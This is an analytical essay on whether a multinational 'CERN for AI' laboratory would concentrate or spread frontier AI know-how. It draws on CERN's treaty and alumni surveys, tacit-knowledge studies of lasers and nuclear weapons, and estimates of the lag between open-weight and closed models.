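# Whether a CERN for AI would concentrate or spread frontier AI know-how

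## What people mean by a CERN for AI

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed artificial intelligence laboratory that several countries would support with public money. It would be modelled on, or at least named after, CERN, the particle physics organisation near Geneva. Scientists, think tanks and politicians have called for one since 2017, for reasons that are not always compatible. Some want AI research to belong to the public, some want Europe to catch up with American and Chinese companies, and others want to put the riskiest work in one place.

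Such a laboratory would also change who knows how to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Know-how here means the published ideas, unpublished methods and practical skill gained from doing it before that an organisation needs to build these models, but not the chips, power, data or money. A laboratory spreads know-how if more organisations end up able to do frontier work, and concentrates it if fewer do or if one organisation pulls further ahead of the rest.

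CERN gives some reason to expect either concentration or spread of know-how. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, European states founded it in 1954 to pool expertise and resources for fundamental research on a scale beyond any single country's means. It runs particle accelerators that no university could afford, and it publishes what physicists find with them. Most of those physicists work for other institutes and universities, and many of CERN's own employees are on fixed-term contracts.

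### From Marcus to von der Leyen

According to GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, the first person to publicly propose the idea was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University who had recently sold a machine-learning start-up to Uber. He proposed it on 7 June 2017 at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations event in Geneva. In the rough captions of his session, ITU's *Transformations on the Horizon* (2017), Marcus said that intelligence has many components, so psychologists, neural-network researchers, people from older schools of AI and specialists in program verification would have to work together. He also said that AI ought to be a public good but was on its way to becoming the property of one corporation or a handful of individuals. Nobody was organising research to achieve this, he argued, because companies were busy commercialising the latest technique,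 while academic groups were small and worked too independently of one another. He offered CERN as an example of a better approach. TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) quotes his summary as "lots of people doing AI for the common good". The short phrase "a CERN for AI" appears in MIT Technology Review's report on the summit.

Marcus wanted to pool mainly people. *Panellists At UN* (Kenny, 2017) reports that an official of the World Food Programme asked at the summit who would pay. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that such an institution would not need immense spending on equipment, and Marcus agreed. In an article a month later, excerpted on the blog New Savanna (2017), Marcus envied CERN its thousands of scientists and billions in funding, and proposed an international mission to teach machines to read.

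The remark about equipment has held up less well than the rest of the proposal. By 2024 the cost of equipment had become a main reason for having a joint laboratory. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared the idea with CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion reactor ITER, whose fixed costs exceed the budgets of individual universities and even of some countries. They thought compute, the computing power used to train AI, was heading the same way. This shift matters for know-how because a plan to bring scattered researchers together has a different focus from a plan to buy one very large machine.

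CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* says the idea has been part of the European research confederation's programme since 2018. It calls for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure and for research that stops short of commercial products. In a survey of the European Union's AI policy, Stix (2021) listed "CERN for AI", CLAIRE and ELLIS (a network of machine-learning laboratories) as three proposals for a pan-European AI laboratory. She also called the loss of researchers to other parts of the world a substantial concern. A European laboratory would appeal to people who share that concern partly because it would give researchers a reason to stay.

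In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, took up the comparison when she proposed a European AI Research Council in which Europe could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, quotes this line in its op-ed *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*. In that line, she did not say whether the pool would be a building, a network or a fund. In 2025 she announced InvestAI, a programme of public investment in European AI. GCSP lists it among the projects that have relied on the CERN analogy, along with ICAIN, a computing network that Switzerland launched.

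The think tank, meanwhile, wanted something much bigger. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, it criticised earlier proposals for focusing narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia, and called for an institute able to produce world-leading models. A less ambitious version may come first. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, which is to include a non-profit research laboratory. Its founders say they support open science, but Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* notes that they have not yet chosen the licences for the laboratory's results and models. Much of what other universities and companies can reuse will depend on those licences.

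### One label, several institutions

Sastry and colleagues distinguish four possible purposes for a CERN for AI. It could supply computing power to any large AI research project. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train the most capable models itself, aiming for safety and broadly shared benefit. A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. A "CERN for AI Safety" would study how AI systems behave and how to control them. The four would need rather different staff, and only the second would, by definition, have to work at the frontier.

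RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found many overlapping and competing descriptions of a CERN for AI and drew five concepts from them. It proposes comparing the five using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that examines an organisation's rivals, possible new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers. The aim is to learn which concept would deliver the most value and what obstacles there would be to setting it up. These are sensible questions to ask about a new institution, but one that scored well could still leak or hoard everything it learned.

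The largest count comes from the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, which reportedly catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the name. The exact numbers are uncertain because they come second-hand from a reply to the forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, and the person who posted the reply says that Claude, an AI model, helped write it. It is easier to believe that the proposals vary widely. According to the reply, the catalogue includes a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to secure Europe's position in computing, and a joint project to build frontier models.

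People disagree about form as well as purpose. GCSP asks whether the goal is a central facility, a distributed network or a mechanism for funding research jointly, and who should belong. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has used the comparison differently. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would favour a pause if every other large AI company agreed to one. He said he thought so, and spoke of an old hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) drew near. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) filed the exchange under the heading "A CERN for AI". An agreement among existing companies has little in common with a new European institute, and the two would affect the number of organisations at the frontier quite differently.

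### Open, tiered and closed

A laboratory's purpose does not determine how it would share its results. Sastry and colleagues describe several ways a joint laboratory could let others use a model. It could keep the model on its own machines and let customers in member countries send it requests. It could transfer the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which they call an extremely challenging security problem. Or it could publish the weights once the risks seemed low enough, perhaps after better models had appeared. None of these options would require the laboratory to reveal how it trained the model, since someone who has the weights can run the model without knowing how to make the next one.

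Proposals for a CERN for AI can usefully be sorted by how they would handle knowledge. An open laboratory publishes its results, and usually its models, by default. A tiered laboratory publishes some of its work and secures the rest, so one researcher might write papers on medical applications while colleagues may not discuss their training methods outside the laboratory. A closed project is a joint international effort that does frontier work in secret. In some versions, it is the only such effort that governments permit.

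| Version of the idea | Main activity | Likely treatment of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus's proposal of 2017 | Large interdisciplinary research effort | Open |
| CLAIRE | Publicly owned infrastructure and pre-competitive research | Open |
| Compute provider, in Sastry and colleagues | Computing power for outside research projects | Open if its users publish |
| CERN for AI for Good, in Sastry and colleagues | Energy, medicine and other public goods | Mostly open |
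| CERN for AI Safety, in Sastry and colleagues | Understanding and controlling AI systems | Open or tiered |
| CERN for Frontier AI, in Sastry and colleagues | Training the most capable models | Tiered or closed |

Some of these placements are guesses based on a proposal's stated purpose. Safety research is the hardest to place. Frazier draws on lessons from CERN to propose an international body for research on AI risk, and wants that research to inform regulation, which is hard to do in secret. But a laboratory that studies how dangerous models fail may need access to those models, and probably to unpublished details of how companies made them, so that part of its work would have to stay secret.

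The clearest tiered design is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint that promises researchers world-class resources and freedom while aiming for AI systems people can trust. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, is at the closed end and would merge the existing frontier efforts into a single, highly secure project. He also wants that project to be transparent, so even a closed project need not keep everything secret. The Future of Life Institute (2024) defines a CERN for AI as a megaproject that would centralise the training of frontier models in one facility. This plan is also near the closed end, because the facility would share only the finished models, under the supervision of a separate international agency.

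### Two arguments about know-how

A frontier developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. It needs data, algorithms and compute, and people to produce all three and run the training. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers, so the gain came from their idea. They also say that frontier work now requires both very large computing clusters and the skill to use them effectively. People take that skill with them when they change jobs, so a laboratory that trains many researchers and then sends them elsewhere could do a good deal to spread know-how, even if it never released a model.

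The argument that a CERN for AI would spread know-how has five premises:

1. CERN publishes its results.
2. Most of its researchers are temporary or have an employer elsewhere.
3. Those researchers carry home what they learn.
4. An AI laboratory on CERN's model would work the same way.
5. What its researchers carried home would include frontier know-how.

If all five hold, the laboratory would spread frontier know-how to the universities, companies and governments for which its people work next.

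The first three premises are claims about physics that CERN's rules and records can support or undermine. The fourth is a claim about design, and calling a project a "CERN for AI" does not make it true. Wright warned in a 2023 course project that the parallel with CERN can give people a false sense that they know how to set up an adequate institution, when it is unclear whether the proposals rely on the same mechanism. An open laboratory with short contracts would meet the fourth premise almost by definition, while a closed project would not meet it on publication and perhaps not on staffing.

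I expect the fifth premise to be the hardest to defend. It requires the laboratory to be at the frontier, but according to the reply under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a new European laboratory would be two or three generations of models behind the leaders unless the leaders paused. That is one person's forecast, drafted with an AI model's help. If it is right, the laboratory's alumni would have little to teach OpenAI, but they could still teach a university group or a smaller company a great deal. The number of organisations close behind the frontier might then grow while the number at the frontier stayed the same.

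The conclusion also needs a sixth premise, that researchers will have the resources to use their know-how when they return home. A physicist who leaves CERN can often keep working on its data from a university office, but a researcher who has learned to train a model on tens of thousands of chips needs an employer who has the chips. Know-how can therefore reach a new organisation without enabling it to do frontier work.

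The rival argument is that a CERN for AI would concentrate the ability to do frontier work in one place. Frontier training costs more than most institutions can pay, so governments would pool their money to buy one large cluster, leaving less for national ones. Sastry and colleagues count this in the plan's favour, since the more a country invests in the joint project, the less likely it is to be hiding another of similar size. Researchers would move to the shared cluster, and those who later left would find nothing comparable to work with. If the project also absorbed the existing developers, as Brundage proposes, there would immediately be fewer of them.

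People who accept this argument still disagree about whether the result would be good. One secure site may be cheaper to protect than many, if every additional frontier developer brings large safety and security risks. Sastry and colleagues raise that possibility without endorsing it, and note that several institutions trying different approaches might innovate faster. In the worst case they describe, an oppressive or illegitimate government takes control of the single organisation and gains a monopoly on the technology.

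Pooling resources concentrates know-how when the money, chips and people would otherwise have sustained several frontier projects, or when the new laboratory absorbs existing ones. In other cases it can spread know-how. Seven countries that could not support a frontier developer alone might support one together, and if the American and Chinese companies carried on as before, the world would have one more frontier developer. That counts as spread under the definition above, at least until the laboratory starts hiring the best people away from weaker developers.

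Both arguments can also be true of the same laboratory. Chips are physical objects, so whoever owns them can keep others from using them. Algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict, as Sastry and colleagues point out. A joint laboratory might therefore hold a growing share of the world's computing power while departing staff took its methods elsewhere. How much that would matter depends on which parts of the know-how people can take with them, and which are of little use without the laboratory's computers and their former colleagues.

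## What frontier AI know-how consists of and how it travels

Published ideas, unpublished methods and practical skill travel in different ways, so a CERN for AI could spread one of them quickly and another hardly at all. An organisation also has to combine them, because a company full of skilled people can still fail if it cannot coordinate its staff, data and computers on the same model.

### Four layers, and the weights

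Published ideas spread most easily, through papers, conference talks and released code, and nobody can take them back afterwards. The main obstacle is a developer's decision not to publish, although readers also have to work out which of many papers to believe.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, and that someone could write down. Examples include a recipe for mixing training data and a setting that keeps large training runs from breaking down. Such a secret may fit on a page, so an employee can take it to a new job, a thief can copy it, and a researcher can let it slip in conversation. Companies slow the spread with confidentiality agreements and by telling employees only what they need for their own work, but they cannot stop a rival from finding the same method independently.

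Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by working beside those who have it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives a definition from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who describe it as knowledge that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, so documents alone will not transfer it. In AI, it might be the ability to tell from early signs that a run on thousands of chips is going wrong, or to judge which of ten small experiments deserves a large one. It moves when people change jobs or work together for a while. The shortage of people who can teach it and the time it takes to learn limit its spread.

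The remaining layer is an organisation's ability to combine the other three. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country would need to make a nuclear weapon, including uranium, physicists, money and institutions able to manage a large construction project. A frontier developer similarly has to decide which experiments get chips, merge the work of separate teams into one training run, and notice when one team's improvement damages another's. No single employee knows how to do all of this. This ability can move if a whole team leaves together or one company buys another, but otherwise a newcomer has to build it.

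Model weights are a product of this know-how rather than a fifth layer of it.

| | What carries it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Papers, talks, released code | Decisions not to publish |
| Algorithmic secrets | Departing staff, theft, loose talk | Secrecy, contracts, trade-secret law |
| Tacit knowledge | People changing jobs, visits, joint work | Few teachers, slow learning |
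| Organisational ability | Whole teams moving, company takeovers | The time a new institution needs to learn to work |
| Model weights (a product of know-how) | Public release, licensing, theft | Computer security, decisions not to release |

Imitation is harder to place in the table. A developer can send many questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. This passes on some of the rival model's abilities but very little of how the rival built it.

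### Lasers and bombs

Much of the evidence for tacit knowledge comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a small gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in early 1968 and announced it two years later, after a period of military secrecy. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed scientists at five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. The case was convenient to study because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked.

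The laser equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that learned to build one had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve links that Collins mapped involved people moving for a long period.

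Some of the difficulty was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that articles in the field prove that their writers have done something but don't enable anyone else to do it. Laboratories that felt they were competing answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A visitor who did not know what to ask could leave without the crucial detail.

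But secrecy was only part of it, because the builders did not always know which details mattered. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. Someone working from a circuit diagram would put it on the bench, and the wire to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Builders could also think a detail mattered when it did not. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be very precise, and found them impossible to make. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked well.

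Sometimes the delay is much longer. Russian physicists measured how well sapphire sustains a vibration, but nobody in the West could repeat their result until the summer of 1999, about twenty years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to a failure to transfer tacit knowledge.

These studies do not show that tacit knowledge is an impassable barrier. Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help, and reported that a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. People can also write down more as they come to understand a technique. A later article on the laser included scale drawings and part numbers. However, an American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned its authors, and changed the electrode material as a result.

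Unlike a laser, a program can also be copied exactly, so a team with the same code, data and chips as another should get much the same model. The team is more likely to need tacit knowledge when it trains a model ten times larger, uses different chips or has to find out why a run failed. Every new frontier model involves changes like these, so tacit knowledge probably matters more for building the next model than for repeating the last one.

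Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing these weapons too. If design work stopped and the designers had nobody to teach, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, have been uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them, even though the documents still existed.

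In a summary of the work for The Independent, they wrote that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected producing plutonium and enriched uranium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. This is evidence for the organisational layer of know-how as much as for personal skill, since the staff had to produce parts that fitted together.

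Frontier AI know-how is unlikely to be lost altogether while several companies practise it every day. The risk is greater for a new laboratory that hires researchers for a few years at a time. If experienced staff leave before newcomers have worked beside them on a large training run, the laboratory may keep all its documents but lose the ability to do what they describe.

### Weights without people, people without weights

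Suppose two governments each own a large cluster of chips but have no frontier developer. The first obtains the weights of a frontier model and the software to run it, but hires none of the people who built it. The second hires fifty of those people, who bring no weights or files.

The first government starts far ahead because it can give its ministries, companies and army a frontier model and train the model further on its own data. Its engineers can learn the model's size and internal design from the files, but not what data the developer used, which experiments failed or why the developer chose this design over others. If the developer releases a better model a year later, this government will have an old model and only a modest head start on making a new one.

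The second government has no model to run, so its new staff must collect data, write training software and test it on small models. Their first serious model could well be worse than the one they left behind, but they can make a second and a third. How well they do depends on which fifty people they are, because a group that includes nobody who prepared the training data lacks a large part of the knowledge it needs. They also have to learn to work together in an institution less than a month old. Collins's laser builders often failed after a first visit and had to go back or telephone for more help, which people who have joined a rival can rarely do.

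A CERN for AI could give its member countries either finished models or the know-how to build them. If it published its weights but kept the same staff for decades, member countries would have its models but few people at home who knew how to build them. If it kept the weights secret and sent its researchers home every few years, member countries could build their own models, provided that they had the chips. When founders announce that a laboratory will "share its results", they could mean either arrangement.

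### What companies publish and what staff take with them

The leading developers disclose little about how they train their models. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology, publishes a table of hundreds of models. The table has no figure for the computing power used to train Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it marks the figure for GPT-5 as speculative. It has estimates for several Chinese models with published weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Epoch may not have estimated the missing figures yet. But computing power is one of the more basic facts about a training run, and outsiders would need to know far more to repeat one.

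Companies have started to publish more about other things. In September 2026, Anthropic released measurements of how much of its research AI does, how it monitors its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and how it divides computing power between safety and other work. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, OpenAI had said the day before that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI. Such disclosures help governments and outside researchers judge how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous it is, but they would do little to help a competitor train a model.

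*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for loosening AI rules to win a race, argues that when staff leave, confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may stop them from disclosing specific information but not from taking their expertise, methods and general insights with them. According to the legal scholarship it cites, this is because trade-secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. The law therefore gives some protection to algorithmic secrets but almost none to tacit knowledge. A company has a much better case against an engineer who copies its training code onto a private laptop than against one who has become good at spotting a failing run.

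The same work cites high turnover as a reason to expect know-how to cross borders, along with the fact that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China. That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because it does not show how many of these researchers moved back or what they had learned by then.

### The four-month lag

AI know-how has been spreading for years without a joint laboratory. One common measure of this spread is how far open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, lag behind closed ones. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Its previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

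To get this figure, Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available, found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days since then. It then averaged those counts. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the test scores. This standard is generous, and when Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

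The average gap in scores also suggests that four months is too low an estimate. The gap was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Other estimates vary with what the researchers tested:

- On cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026.
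- The newsletter Interconnects finds a gap of roughly three to seven months on Epoch's index since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. It warns that the index relies on simple test set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.
- A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.
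- Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses votes by people who compare models' answers. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024.

A lag of between four months and a year is short, but it does not show that frontier know-how has already spread almost everywhere. A developer can close much of the gap by distillation without learning how to get ahead of the model it copied. It also benefits from knowing what is possible. Most of the British scientists in Collins's study learned from a short note in New Scientist that the laser worked at all, and developers who see a rival succeed can similarly stop wondering whether an approach is worth the money. If the leaders stopped releasing their models, a follower that depended on these advantages would slow down, while one with the full know-how would carry on.

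Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. The leading companies also do not always release their most capable models, so outsiders may be comparing open-weight models with models that these companies have already surpassed internally.

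The followers may also know more than the lag suggests. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and it scores within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained it with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Moonshot could have excellent methods and do better still with more chips, or it could have saved computing power by learning from stronger models. The first explanation would suggest that the know-how has spread and the second that it has not, but we cannot tell from test scores which is right.

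A lag also doesn't measure how many organisations are near the frontier. Epoch compares only the best open-weight model with the best closed one, so the result would be the same whether one company or twenty were four months behind. Stanford HAI provides more useful figures on the number of developers. In March 2026 it placed six companies in the top tier of the same voting-based ranking: Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, which were close together, followed by Alibaba and DeepSeek. Know-how has clearly reached several organisations in two countries, but it is much less clear that it has reached Europe's universities and smaller companies, which many supporters of a CERN for AI want to help.

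### Know-how inside the models

So far, the know-how has been in documents, people and institutions. Some of it may now be moving into AI systems as they do more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working entirely on its own). "Leads" means AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL4 or at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

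The change was fast. Mint gives a starting point of less than 1 percent in February, while The Business Times, carrying a Reuters report, gives 1 percent in March. But Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from its own records, including messages on Slack, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The index measures who does the work, and people who delegate a task to Claude may still know how to do it themselves.

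A result from Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, comes closer to tacit knowledge. According to a summary by gentic.news, the company compared the next steps its researchers chose with those its models suggested. The best model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing what to try next is the sort of judgement people are thought to learn from experienced colleagues. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which project is worth starting, and Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing projects.

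Other figures from the company need more caution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as their 2021–2025 average. That does not mean eight times as much progress, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. In a poll of 130 research staff, which gentic.news also describes, the median respondent estimated that an early version of a new model increased their output about fourfold. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had already reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed to research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

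Researchers disagree about whether a machine can have tacit knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), whose title refers to Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea, summarises both sides. Budding argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in one technical sense, concerning how a system organises information internally. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge shared in conversation within small expert groups, and that language models cannot currently reach this knowledge. Their argument may apply less well to a company whose researchers discuss most of their work in writing. If Claude can read those discussions, it has access to part of the expert conversation that outsiders miss.

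Human judgement also enters a model during training. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) describes how people ranked alternative replies from a language model and how their rankings shaped its later training. It calls the result tacit machine knowledge, which a company can sell to customers worldwide. It also argues that buying access does not by itself give a customer organisational knowledge, because the model comes without the customer's context or aims. The same probably holds for AI research. Claude's 26 percent comes from a company with its own code, tools and experienced supervisors, and the same model might lead far less of the work in a laboratory without these.

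If the trend continues, the government with only the weights could use the model to write its training software, run its experiments and suggest what to try next. It would still need people to supervise this work, but perhaps fewer of them and with less experience. The fifty people hired by the other government might be less useful than expected, since they did some of their old work with a model they had to leave behind.

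## How CERN spreads expertise and what it keeps in one place

CERN passes on know-how by publishing its results, by bringing in visiting scientists who later go home or change careers, and by buying equipment from companies that learn from the work. Its accelerators and much of the skill of running them stay at CERN.

### A treaty that requires publication

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical results or make them generally available in some other way. Under the treaty, CERN does purely scientific research, with "no concern with work for military requirements". An amendment takes effect only if every member state accepts it in writing, so any one country can block a change to these rules.

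Not every laboratory has this protection. DESY, a research centre in Germany, commits itself to peaceful research in its guiding principles, but in June 2024 its directorate opened a discussion about whether to allow military work. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025), which opposes the idea, reports protests and a petition against it. The founders of an open AI laboratory would have a similar choice between a promise that a later director could withdraw and a treaty that might take years to negotiate.

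CERN's Convention also lets the organisation train researchers, arrange exchanges of scientists and advise other institutions. Member states must help people and scientific information move for CERN's work, but they need not share anything if they think doing so would harm their security. The laboratory therefore has a much stronger duty to be open than the governments that pay for it. On the same terms, a member of a CERN for AI could read everything the laboratory published while keeping its own defence ministry's models secret.

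The publication rule covers only results, so a physicist can publish the mass of a particle without explaining how engineers keep the accelerator running. Founders who copied the rule for an AI laboratory would have to decide whether "results" included a model's weights or its training recipe.

Even published work can travel slowly or reach well-connected people first. *Formalizing Informal Communication* (Roth, 2025) describes how theoretical physicists after the Second World War avoided journal delays by sending one another preprints, or early versions of their papers. The preprints contained practical instructions and theoretical tools, but they circulated privately, so a physicist without the right contacts had to wait. In the early 1960s, CERN's library began asking researchers for their preprints and announcing them to the whole field in a regular newsletter.

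Private circulation gradually became less common, because a paper that only a few colleagues had seen did little to show who had made an advance. From the mid-1970s, physicists mailed printed preprints to long distribution lists when they submitted the papers to journals. This helped them take up online archives quickly in the 1990s. But Roth notes that the system put people who were not close to the large laboratories at a disadvantage.

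The Convention did not require CERN to run a newsletter, and the publication rule might have helped outsiders much less without the librarians' work. AI researchers already share papers online, so a new laboratory would not need to build a similar system. Getting its staff to write down the details that companies leave out would be harder.

CERN now publishes its Yellow Reports, a series of monographs, under an open licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them with credit. One volume, *Study on the career trajectories of people with a working experience* (Bianchin, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2019), is a survey of people who have worked at CERN, done at the organisation's request.

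### Visitors on other payrolls

Papers carry only part of the know-how, so it matters who gets to work at CERN in person. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, reports around 12,000 researchers from more than 70 countries, with 170 data centres in 36 countries analysing the data from their experiments. Most are not CERN employees. CERN's *Personnel Statistics 2019* (2020) count visiting researchers, or "users", as associated members, separately from staff members and fellows. A typical user has a job or a doctoral place at a university or national institute and does much of the work there.

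Bianchin and colleagues found that experimental physicists generally did their research at their home institutes and that only a small fraction spent long periods at CERN. Their data on where respondents lived are consistent with this. Of the 1,935 respondents who still worked in particle physics, 428 lived in Switzerland and 169 in France, which borders Geneva. Even if all 597 had worked at CERN, which is unlikely, they would have made up less than a third of the total.

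The Centre for Future Generations has claimed that CERN "employs" some 70 percent of leading particle physicists. That may be a fair estimate of how many rely on CERN's experiments, depending on who counts as leading, but it is misleading about who employs them. The figure could mislead anyone planning an AI laboratory, because if CERN did employ that many, universities would have lost most of their best teachers and supervisors in the field. Physicists who use CERN keep their posts at their home institutions, so their students and colleagues can go on learning from them.

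Short contracts also keep people moving. CERN's Theory Department has a small core of staff and many more fellows, associates and visitors. Most of the contracts that present and past members reported to Bianchin and colleagues were two-year fellowships, which usually go to young physicists who do not yet have a permanent job.

Much of the movement of people through CERN depends on university posts rather than CERN's own contracts. Among the experimental physicists still in the field, 40 percent had permanent or tenure-track positions. The rest were students, postdoctoral researchers or people on other temporary contracts, presumably mostly with their home institutes. An AI laboratory could copy CERN's fellowships and still miss most of this movement if universities had no posts for its visitors.

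Visitors whose home institutions lack AI chips would also need to use the laboratory's. A CERN for AI could give them remote access to its computers, but this would leave less computing time for training its own largest model. The laboratory might therefore find it hard to both serve thousands of users and stay at the frontier.

### Where people go after CERN

In 2016, CERN's Director-General, Fabiola Gianotti, set up a group to find out what became of students who had written their theses on its main experiments. The group sent a questionnaire to about 470 people, of whom 282 replied. It then opened the survey to anyone who had worked with CERN, contacting them through the mailing lists of five experiments, the heads of research institutes and social networks such as LinkedIn. By October 2017 it had 2,692 replies, including 757 from people who had left particle physics.

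Bianchin and colleagues report in their main analysis that 58 percent of those who had left worked in the private sector, although they give 63 percent in their conclusions. Another 28 percent worked in the public sector, and 5 percent were unemployed. The most common destinations were information technology and academia, and many also went into finance and consulting. Typical jobs were software engineer, analyst, manager and consultant. Asked which skills from CERN mattered in their present work, people most often chose programming, data analysis and logical thinking. They also mentioned working in international groups and under pressure.

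Many of them wanted more job security than physics offered. For 43 percent, the path to a permanent position was too uncertain, and 24 percent had failed to find one (people could give several reasons). CERN's know-how reaches other industries partly because particle physics trains more people than it can keep. In a field with plenty of well-paid permanent jobs, a laboratory might need a rule to get the same movement of people into other industries.

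Theorists were much more likely to stay in the field, and only four of the 169 who answered a separate questionnaire had left. After a fellowship or short-term staff contract at CERN, 41 percent moved into a permanent post and 16 percent into a tenure-track one. On average, about 35 percent of their publications came from collaborations that had started at CERN. They valued being users more for the chance to meet other theorists and start joint work than for the chance to promote their own. This is closer to what supporters of an open AI laboratory have in mind, because the know-how goes back to universities and people keep using it there.

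These percentages describe only the people who answered, about 20 to 30 percent of those contacted and about 17 percent of the theorists. Bianchin and colleagues did not correct for this, and they warn that the replies do not represent everyone who has worked at CERN. Most of the leavers in the survey had left within the previous six or seven years, because earlier ones were harder to find. People whose time at CERN did not help their careers may also have been less willing to respond. The survey had no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether the leavers would have learned to program just as well somewhere else. It is still good evidence that hundreds of people took technical skills from CERN into other kinds of work.

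The table gives some idea of which countries benefit by comparing the nationalities of people who had left particle physics with where they lived when they answered the survey.

| Country | Leavers with this nationality | Leavers living there |
|---|---|---|
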